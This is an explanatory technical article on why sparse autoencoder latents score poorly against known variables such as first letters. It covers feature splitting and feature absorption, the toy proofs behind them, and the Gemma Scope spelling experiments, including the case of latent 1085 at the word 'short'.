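# Feature splitting and feature absorption as causes of apparent misses when scoring sparse autoencoders

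## What counts as a miss when a sparse autoencoder is scored against known variables?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. One part might respond to French text and another to words beginning with S. Nobody has a full list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't score the whole SAE against one. Instead, they pick a property whose value they know for every input, called a reference variable, and check whether any part of the SAE tracks it. Examples are a word's first letter or the piece on a given chess square. A poor match can mean that the SAE failed to learn the variable, or that it holds the information in a form the scoring method doesn't count.

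### Directions, latents and dictionaries

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for an input is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly the concept applies. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more concepts than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

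Overlap causes few errors when most concepts are absent from most inputs. The smallest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues stores two yes-or-no concepts in a single number: the first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so the sign shows which one is present. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur together in 1 in 10,000 inputs.

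An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. In the standard version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give alongside several newer designs, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The left-hand step, the encoder, compares $x$ with a large set of learned directions and uses the ReLU function to set negative results to zero. Each entry of $h$ is one latent. The right-hand step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector by summing the decoder directions (columns of $W_D$) of the latents that fire, each scaled by its latent's activation. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the whole set is its dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

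Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that only a few latents fire on any input. The average number that do is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. (Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations.)

This objective doesn't refer to human concepts. A latent is a trained hidden unit that may or may not match one. Older papers called both the unit and the concept a "feature", which caused confusion. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reserves "latent" for the hidden unit and "feature" for the idealised concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction.

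### From labels to a score

Scoring requires labels that record which concepts are present in each sample. Synthetic data come with exact labels. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), for example, builds artificial activations from 16,384 known directions packed into 768 dimensions. For a real language model, somebody has to label text, and the choice of negative examples affects the result. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of searching for units that detect politicians. A unit for politics in general will pass the test if the dataset holds only names of people, and a unit for people in general will pass if the negatives are random words, because few random words name a person.

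The next step is to find a matching latent. For each of the 26 first letters they used as reference variables, Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to that of a classifier trained for that letter. Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by how much their mean activation differs between positive and negative examples. Scoring also requires a rule for when a latent counts as firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use any activation above zero, as does *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), so a weak response counts the same as a strong one.

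With labels and firings in hand, the scorer counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases on which it fires. F1, their harmonic mean, is low if either is low. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Looking at precision and recall separately can help explain a low score. Gurnee and colleagues read high precision with low recall as a sign that the unit tracks something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit tracks a broader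 concept, or several unrelated ones.

The last step is to average the scores, and papers average over different things. Chanin and colleagues average over letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents, scoring each against the concept it matches best. At their recommended width of 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 of the 16,384 concepts are not the best match for any latent, so the average excludes them. A variable missing from the dictionary therefore lowers an average over variables but does not affect an average over latents.

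To interpret a low score, researchers compare the SAE with a linear probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) that they train with labels directly on the model's activations, without the SAE. If the probe predicts the variable well, the activations contain the information, and any shortfall in the SAE's score is due to its dictionary or the scoring rule.

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k selected units. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it to locate concepts in ordinary neurons. Finding the best set of k units is computationally hard in general, so most methods rank the units individually and keep the top k. Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to latents with k set to 1, 2 and 5. They concentrate on k = 1 because they consider one latent per concept ideal for a human reader, but they acknowledge that a model may well spread a concept over several.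 With k = 1, a dictionary that spreads a variable over two clean latents scores lower than one that keeps it in a single latent.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several latents each cover a recognisable part of one general variable. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. In one dictionary, two latents align with "starts with L", with latent 7112 firing on lowercase l and latent 7657 on uppercase L.

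Suppose that 60 of 100 L-words are lowercase and that each of the two latents detects its own part perfectly. The better latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75, while a probe with access to both would have an F1 of 1. The match gets worse as the number of pieces grows, which Suvorikova and colleagues quantify with an idealised model. They compare a single general latent with a set of latents that divide its inputs and together reproduce its activations exactly. The similarity between the general latent and any one piece, measured by how strongly they fire together, is the square root of that piece's share of the total squared activation. This is 0.71 for two equal pieces and 0.32 for ten, even though no information has been lost.

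In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire on some cases because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. Latent 6510, in another Gemma Scope dictionary, looks like a detector for words that start with S, and Chanin and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.81. It does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, responding to variants of that one word, and its decoder direction contains a component of "starts with S". When the researchers switched latent 1085 off, the language model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" fell sharply, so this latent had been supplying the information. Latent 6510 is the main latent, the one that best tracks the reference variable, and latent 1085 is the absorbing latent. Training favours this arrangement because it needs one fewer active latent.

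*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten S-words. The main latent fires on seven of them and other latents cover the remaining three, so the main latent's recall is 70%. If it fires only on S-words, its F1 is 0.82. Its F1 would be the same if no latent covered the other three words.

An apparent miss is a low match score, or a latent that stays inactive on a positive case, when the dictionary still represents the variable. Researchers usually interpret a latent by inspecting the examples that activate it most strongly, but this will not reveal apparent misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that those examples don't show what a latent fails to do.

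*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Under splitting, the sets of the narrower latents barely overlap and together make up the general set. Under absorption, the main latent's set lacks part of a more specific concept that it ought to contain. The absorption condition is too loose on its own because it also covers inputs that no latent picks up, so a count of misses is a poor measure of absorption unless one also checks which other latents fired. The paper's measurements support this. Across 36 dictionaries for the small model Gemma-2-2B, the rate of absorption correlated at 0.95 with misses where another latent fired instead, but at only 0.15 with misses of all kinds.

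### Four readings of a low score

A low score for the best latent has at least four possible explanations. The dictionary may have split the variable across several latents, a more specific latent may have absorbed part of it, a latent may mix it with other variables, or the variable may be absent.

Splitting tends to show up as a jump in F1 when a probe can use more latents. When Chanin and colleagues raised the number of latents, k, from one to two, F1 jumped for the letter L but hardly changed for N. Absorption usually produces no such jump, because an absorbing latent often covers a single word and its variants, so each extra latent recovers little of the missing recall.

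Mixing is more likely to appear as low precision. A dictionary with too few latents can merge concepts that often occur together into one latent, which Shi and colleagues list as a failure separate from splitting and absorption. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of the words starting with it. The words that latent fired on closely matched the words starting with the letter in only 5% of dictionary-letter pairs. Most of the latents were too wide. The latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a variable closer to "b near the start". This is not clearly an error. The model itself may merge concepts, as Shi and colleagues note, and a dictionary that merges them too describes the model correctly even though it disagrees with the human label.

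Absence is the hardest of the four to establish. Zhang and colleagues warn that even if no latent fires on every case of a concept, the dictionary may still contain the concept in some other form. If a linear probe succeeds on the activation vectors but fails on the full set of latents, the dictionary has probably lost the variable, or at least no longer holds it in linear form. If the probe fails on the activation vectors too, the model may never have represented the variable, in which case the dictionary is not at fault. But a linear probe can also fail on a variable that the model does represent. In Shi and colleagues' example of two concepts stored in one number, no linear readout explains more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare the concepts are, while a readout with a ReLU explains about 99% when each occurs in 1% of inputs.

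Losing a variable that the activations contain should clearly count against the dictionary. Whether the other misses count depends on what someone wants the latents for. Chanin and colleagues don't think the uppercase and lowercase split is necessarily harmful, since both halves are easy to identify and a pair may even be more useful than a single latent. They judge absorption more harshly, because its exceptions look arbitrary and a person who relies on one latent to flag biased or deceptive behaviour would get no warning of the cases it skips. Those exceptions are harmless to a researcher who asks only whether the reconstruction preserves first letters, because latent 1085 supplies the missing direction for "short".

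Some splits also deserve less leniency than others. Shi and colleagues describe a finding by Makelov and colleagues in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In a task about names, a two-valued position variable was spread across at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no discernible common meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. A rule that counts any group of latents whose firings add up to the variable could credit those ten as readily as the two L latents, even though a person can name both halves of the L split but none of the ten.

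## How do splitting and absorption arise, and how do they lower a score?

Splitting and absorption both lower the loss that SAE training minimises, so training an SAE more thoroughly would not remove them. Splitting depends mainly on how many latents are available, while absorption depends on which concepts occur together.

### Wider dictionaries learn narrower latents

Researchers first noticed splitting when they compared dictionaries of different widths. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) recounts an example that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. A dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary, with 4,096 latents, had separate ones for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text.

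Zhang and colleagues write splitting in terms of sets. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate the broad latent, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrower ones, then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \quad \text{for } j \neq l.$$

The pieces hardly overlap because overlap would be expensive: an input that lies in several pieces would activate several latents at once.

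The saving is easy to see for a concept that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle. Suppose that one latent's decoder direction points north and another's points east, both with length 1. To rebuild a point on the unit circle to the north-east, both latents have to fire at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. A latent that points north-east can do it alone with an activation of 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how SAEs can tile such a feature with more and more latents, each active on a smaller part of it. If each latent responds to only one feature, and different features occupy separate parts of the activation space, the expected loss is a sum over features:

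$$\sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest expected loss on it with $n_i$ latents. An extra latent can therefore lower the loss more by subdividing a common feature than by covering a rare one that has no latent yet.

The pieces need not mean anything to a person. Shi and colleagues discuss a distribution of inputs for which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. Dorrell also shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the data break up into rays, with a latent for each distinct direction. The number of latents that share a variable therefore depends partly on the width the researcher chose.

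Researchers disagree about which level of detail is real. One view is that the narrow latents are the language model's true units, and a small dictionary merges them for lack of room. The other is that the general concepts are basic, and the narrow latents are combinations of them that reduce the SAE's total activity. Dorrell argues that an SAE would split a hierarchy even if the language model represented both of its levels, so splitting alone can't settle the question.

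### Why sparsity produces absorption

Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. The general concept is the parent and the specific one is the child. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, a child concept $C_i$ lies inside a parent concept $C_j$, and absorption occurs when

$$\mu(C_i \cap \theta_{C_j}^{c}) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ measures how often inputs occur and $\theta_{C_j}^{c}$ is the set of inputs on which the parent's latent does not fire.

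Chanin and colleagues prove that such a gap in the parent latent's firing lowers the loss in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent and $f_2$ the direction of the child, both of length 1 and at right angles. An input contains the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, both concepts with probability $p_{11}$, and otherwise neither. Two latents represent them, with weights that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

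| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When the parent occurs alone, the parent latent fires at 1, the child latent stays off, and the output is $f_1$, as it should be. When both concepts occur, the term $-\delta f_2$ in the encoder reduces the parent latent's activation to $1 - \delta$. The child latent fires at 1, and its decoder supplies the part of the parent direction that is now missing:

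$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$. The total activation is 1 when the parent occurs alone and $2 - \delta$ when both concepts occur, which gives an expected sparsity cost of

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Under full absorption, the parent latent never fires when the child is present.

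One assumption in this proof looks suspicious. The child latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ rises, and the penalty takes no account of that growth. If training allowed this in general, an SAE could shrink its penalty at will by scaling activations down and decoder directions up. Dorrell's version of the objective rules it out by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The child latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to produce the same output, and the cost becomes

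$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

This still falls as $\delta$ rises, but only to 0.27. Absorption saves less than the proof suggests, and it remains worthwhile.

The proof also compares only one family of weights, so it leaves open whether a quite different dictionary would do better without absorption. Dorrell's more general result gives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet. Under these conditions, no latent is active only when another is, which rules out a child latent that always fires alongside its parent.

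For two latents whose decoder directions are at right angles, the condition is that some weighted average of the child latent's activations on inputs where the parent latent is off must equal the child's average over the whole dataset. In a hierarchy, the child latent is off whenever the parent latent is, so every such weighted average is zero and the condition fails. The absorbing pair meets the corresponding condition because each of its latents fires on some inputs where the other is off.

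Dorrell's analysis leaves the encoder unrestricted, so absorption does not depend on the limits of a particular encoder. Real SAEs also satisfied the conditions on their own training data, but violated them more as datasets became less similar to that data.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with four dog breeds in which one latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the other three breeds. The paper proves that hierarchical concepts give rise to such patterns at partial minima of the loss, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Training can settle at such a point, which would help explain why absorption persists even when researchers train carefully.

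### Toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. The common feature appeared by chance in a quarter of the inputs that contained any given rare one, so occasional overlap was not enough to cause absorption.

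The researchers then made one of the rare features a child of the common one. It still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only when the common feature was present, which matches the probabilities in the calculation above. The parent latent kept a perfect decoder direction but stopped firing when the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a combination of the parent and child features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly. Since the frequencies and the number of latents had not changed, the hierarchy must have caused the difference.

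Absorption doesn't require an explicit penalty on activations either. A BatchTopK SAE has no such penalty, but keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. Chanin and colleagues trained one on data with twelve features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, while the other ten features each occurred in 15% of inputs. An average input therefore contained 2.14 features, so a dictionary with one latent per feature would slightly exceed the limit of $k = 2$. (One caption gives $k$ as 12, but that would hardly limit a model with twelve features.) Absorption reduces the average number of activations needed to 1.90, because an input with both parent and child needs only one latent for the two. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern, since it could use the saved activations to improve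 reconstruction.

In all these cases, absorption makes the parent latent's encoder direction differ from its decoder direction. An obvious remedy is to tie the two, so that each latent uses the same direction for both. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the first toy experiments, reports that tied SAEs had seemed to solve the problem there, but that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something similar. In further toy experiments, tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than there were true features. This may explain the Gemma result, since an SAE for a language model may well have too few latents.

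### What happens to the scores

If a latent has no false positives and a recall of $r$, its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$. In the hierarchical toy case, the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and its latent fires on 20%, so recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.889. The child latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain the child, so its F1 is 1. The parent latent scores higher when the two are compared by decoder direction, because its decoder matches the parent direction exactly. The child latent's decoder points halfway between the two features, so its cosine similarity with the child direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707.

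| Score under full absorption | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of encoder with true direction | 0.707 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of decoder with true direction | 1.00 | 0.707 |

Scoring by firings thus lowers the parent's score, while scoring by decoder directions lowers the child's. Using only one kind of score would make one latent look faulty and the other perfect, although both differ from the true features for the same reason. The child latent's decoder is exactly as close to the parent direction as to the child direction, which is a problem for any rule that pairs latents with concepts by decoder direction. Encoder directions give the same result as firings, since the encoder determines when a latent fires.

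The four dog breeds show how absorption gradually becomes splitting. Suppose the breeds are equally common and the reference variable is "dog". If only Border Collies have their own latent, the general latent covers the other three breeds, with a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.857. As more breeds get their own latents, the general latent covers fewer dogs. Once all four breeds have one, the general latent covers none, and the best match for "dog" is a latent for a single breed, with a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The loss can be smaller when the score compares decoder directions. If each breed latent's decoder direction combines the dog direction with an equally strong breed direction at right angles to it, its cosine with the dog direction is still 0.707.

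### Partial absorption and the firing threshold

In the cases so far, the parent latent was either fully on or fully off when the child was present. Chanin and colleagues found activations in between when they let the strength of the parent feature vary slightly around 1. The parent latent fired at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone at full strength, but at only 0.22 when both features were at full strength. With the child present, it fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and did not fire at all when it was 0.75. They call this partial absorption.

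These figures fit the formulas above with $\delta$ at about 0.78. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent direction whenever it fires at its usual strength, and the parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 in one case and 0.12 in the other. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much, and the parent latent can't correct this because activations can't be negative. A higher $\delta$ would save more activation but make such overshoots more common, which limits how far absorption goes.

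Partial absorption also appeared in an experiment where the parent was present in only 95% of the child's occurrences. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.33. When the child occurred alone, its latent still added some of the parent direction, and this error offset part of the reduction in the activity penalty. The outcome therefore depends on how heavily training penalises activity relative to error, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the original write-up of the toy experiments, reports this dependence.

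Imperfect hierarchies of this kind are probably the normal case in language models. In Zhang and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, about half of the tokens (words or word pieces) that activated an absorbing latent did not start with the letter whose direction it had absorbed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the inputs that activate an absorbing latent are almost never a subset of those that activate the parent latent. They conclude that the two concepts involved in absorption overlap, rather than the parent containing the child. The subset finding supports this conclusion less strongly than the token finding, because even in a perfect hierarchy, full absorption leaves the two latents firing on entirely separate inputs.

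Partial absorption makes a firing-based score depend on the threshold. In the toy case with $\delta$ at 0.78 and both features at full strength whenever they occur, the parent latent's activation of 0.22 counts as a hit if the threshold is zero, so its recall and F1 are both 1. If the threshold is 0.25, the same activation counts as a miss, and recall drops to 0.8 and F1 to 0.889. In the 95% case, the parent latent's response counts as a hit at any threshold below 0.67, although the child latent has taken over about a third of the parent direction. By contrast, the child latent's decoder direction changes gradually with $\delta$. The cosine between it and its true direction is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is 0.95 in the 95% case and 0.79 when $\delta$ is 0.78.

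Chanin and colleagues faced the same choice when they designed a measure of absorption for language models. Their published version counts a case only if the main latents do not fire at all. They also describe a variant that lets the main latents fire weakly, as long as they contribute no more than a set share of the probe's direction to the reconstruction. With the limit at a quarter, the variant would count the toy case, where the main latent contributes 0.22 of that direction. They consider the looser version better for estimating the total absorption in a dictionary, and the strict one better for judging whether its latents work as classifiers.

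## What did the first-letter spelling experiments find?

The strict measure comes from a study of spelling in real language models, which Chanin and colleagues first posted in September 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. They wanted to know how reliably latents track an easily checked property, and why they do worse at it than a probe.

### A property with certain labels

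A language model receives text as tokens, each represented by a number that stands for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The number for "short" does not indicate that the word starts with S, so the model has to learn that from its training text. Researchers, however, can see how each token is spelled, so they can label every token in the vocabulary with certainty for each of the 26 letters. The negative examples are as certain as the positive ones, which avoids the problem with negatives that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

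Other researchers had already recovered letters from model activations. Chanin and colleagues cite Kaushal and Mahowald, who in 2022 trained small neural networks to identify letters from the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. In 2023, Watkins and Bloom did about as well with linear probes.

First-letter spelling is a narrow test, although its labels are certain. When the study appeared, one reader worried that spelling was too unusual to show how SAEs typically behave. Chanin and colleagues replied that they would expect absorption wherever a common concept occurs together with rarer ones, as "noun" does with "dogs" and "cats", but that this still had to be tested. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* also notes that the study covered only properties of the form "starts with x".

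### The set-up

Each prompt gives the model a few solved examples and then an unsolved one. In one prompt, the first line is "tartan has the first letter: T", the second is "mirth has the first letter: M", and the third stops after "dog has the first letter:". D is the correct continuation. Chanin and colleagues first checked that Gemma-2-2B can do this task. With ten solved examples, it named the first letter with high accuracy for tokens of every length, although it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they grew longer. So when a latent misses a first letter, the reason is seldom that the model can't identify the letter.

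The researchers recorded the residual stream's activation vector at the word in question ("dog" in the example). The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. They used only tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on 80% of these tokens and evaluated both the probes and the latents on the remaining 20%.

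The experiments used more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They cover all 26 layers and a wide range of L0. All are JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The first version of the study listed its reliance on one model and one SAE design as a limitation. For the final version, the researchers also trained their own SAEs, with an ordinary sparsity penalty, on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

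### How the latents compared with the probes

Picking each letter's latent by k-sparse probing with k = 1 gave nearly the same results as picking it by encoder direction. In most cases one latent, or at most a couple, stood out from the thousands of others, so picking the wrong latent does not explain the low scores that followed.

No dictionary matched the probes. In the best ones, the mean F1 over the 26 letters was roughly 0.7, and in many it was far lower. L0 made a large difference, with latents tending to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, because a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.5 gives the same F1 (0.64) as a precision of 0.5 with a recall of 0.9.

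Absorption lowers recall, so it can explain only one side of this pattern. It does not explain why a latent in a high-L0 dictionary also fires on words that start with other letters, which looks more like mixing. Chanin and colleagues therefore offer absorption as a partial explanation of low recall, not as an explanation of the whole gap between latents and probes.

The mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in the later layers. The researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal. Rare letters such as Z scored highest at the lowest L0 available, while other letters peaked at around 30 to 50, so the apparent optimum depends on which variables are averaged.

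One could object that the comparison is unfair because the probe was trained on labels for exactly this task, while the SAE was trained without labels. The researchers answer that they are testing an interpretation. They chose latents that look like first-letter detectors on inspection, so the latents should behave like first-letter detectors, and they fall short of that standard. On this view, the probe shows how well the task can be done from the activations.

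They also tested whether the model uses these latents by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average level on words that start with that letter. If the two latents control the answer, the model should now give the new letter. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best dictionaries substantially shifted the answer to the new letter on average, and narrower dictionaries did better than wider ones. The effect varied widely between words, with some switching completely and others not changing at all. Absorption would produce this variation, because setting the main latent to zero does nothing on a word where it was already zero.

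### What happened at the word "short"

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, belongs to a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. When Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt with the words "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax", the latent fired on every word except "short".

At first sight, the absorbing latent, 1085, has little to do with the letter S. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But a latent's contribution to a direction also depends on how strongly it fires. The researchers report that latent 1085 fires on "short" with about five times the magnitude of latent 6510. Since latent 6510 is silent on "short", the comparison only makes sense with its activation on the other S-words. If that activation is $a$, and both decoder directions have length 1, the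 contributions to the S direction are

$$0.52 \times a = 0.52a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.12 \times 5a = 0.60a.$$

The word "short" thus receives about as much of the S direction as the other words. A scoring rule that counted only latents whose decoder directions are close to the probe would miss latent 1085, even though it supplies the S direction for this word in place of the main latent.

The calculation shows that latent 1085 supplies the S direction, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers switched latents off one at a time, which is called ablation. An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly, and replacing the vector $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would disturb the model before any latent had been touched. They therefore added the reconstruction error back. If latent $i$ has activation $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the model continues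 from

$$(\hat{x} - h_i d_i) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - h_i d_i,$$

so the only change is the loss of that latent's contribution. This also makes the test informative about lost variables. If the dictionary had failed to capture the S in "short", the information would sit in the error term, and it would survive whichever latent the researchers switched off.

They measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct letter $y$ over the other 25:

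$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit of letter $l$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Switching off latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a fall of 6 means that the probability of S, relative to the (geometric) average for the other letters, drops by a factor of about 400.

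This result still allows another explanation. Latent 1085 responds to one word, so most of its decoder direction presumably represents that word's identity and meaning. Later layers might need the word's identity to retrieve its spelling. In that case, switching the latent off would ruin the answer even if its small S component played no part.

The second ablation separates the two explanations. The researchers first removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction by projection. If $p$ is the probe direction with length 1, this amounts to writing

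$$d = 0.12\,p + r,$$

where $r$ is everything in the decoder direction at right angles to $p$. They then subtracted only the contribution of $r$ and left the S component in place. If the model had needed the word's identity, this should have done nearly as much damage as before, since $r$ makes up 98.6% of the squared length of $d$. Instead, the effect all but disappeared, and latent 1085 dropped off the chart of the most influential latents. The S component, with the remaining 1.4%, had been responsible for the first result. For this word in this prompt, then, the dictionary does carry the variable, and the model does rely on it, in a latent that a search for "starts with S" would not find.

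Another reader asked why this should count as a fault of the SAE, since latent 6510 might simply mean "starts with S, but not 'short'" and the mistake might lie in the description people gave it. Chanin and colleagues replied that a better description would not remove the practical problem. Researchers use latents to draw circuits, which are diagrams of how a model produces an answer. A spelling circuit should need only one latent for "starts with E", but with absorption it also needs a separate latent for "Europe" and for every other word whose latent has absorbed the letter.

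### The letter L and the rule for counting splits

A latent can fail to activate because of feature splitting rather than absorption. In a layer 0 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 responds to words starting with a lowercase L and latent 7657 to words starting with an uppercase L, so only latent 7657 activates on "Louise". To avoid counting such cases as absorption, Chanin and colleagues first had to decide which latents jointly make up the main latent.

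The experiments measured feature splitting with k-sparse probes. For each letter, the method trains a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trains an ordinary probe on those, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 15. In one dictionary, the second latent for L raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent added as much as 0.01. An additional latent counts as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so L has two main latents in that dictionary and N has one. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, splits were more common at lower L0.

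The 0.03 rule in effect sets a minimum share of words that a second latent must add. Suppose the main latent never fires on a wrong word and has a recall of 0.70, which gives an F1 of 0.824. To raise F1 by 0.03, an equally precise second latent must bring the joint recall to 0.744, so it must add at least 4.4% of all the words that start with the letter. If the main latent's recall is only 0.30, 2.6% is enough. A latent for the variants of one word falls far short of either figure, which is why the rule works well on spelling.

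The test for splitting does not check whether the pieces mean anything. It would count a latent that covered a random 5% of the S-words as a split, but not one that covered a clearly nameable 2%. It also misses a variable spread over many small latents if each adds too little on its own. The distinction that matters to a person is whether the gap is predictable. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* observes that one can predict that a letter may split into uppercase and lowercase, but not that the S latent will skip "short".

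*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, still uses the rule's 0.03 threshold but accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. Without a minimum F1, the rule can identify splits for a letter that the SAE barely represents.

### From one word to an absorption rate

To find out how common cases like "short" are, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a procedure that they could run on every letter in every dictionary:

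1. Find the main latents for the letter with the 0.03 rule.
2. Collect the words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each latent were switched off.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 1.0.

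Switching latents off one at a time would be slow on this scale, so step 3 uses an approximation called integrated gradients, which estimates the effects from the slope of the model's output. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorption cases}}{\text{number of positive words that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

If the probe gets 1,000 words right for a letter and the main latents are silent on 300 of them, the researchers would test 200 of the 300. If 80 of those met the conditions, they would estimate 120 cases of absorption in all, and the absorption rate would be 0.12. The main latents miss 30% of the words, but absorption as defined here accounts for only an estimated 40% of those misses, so a low absorption rate is compatible with poor recall.

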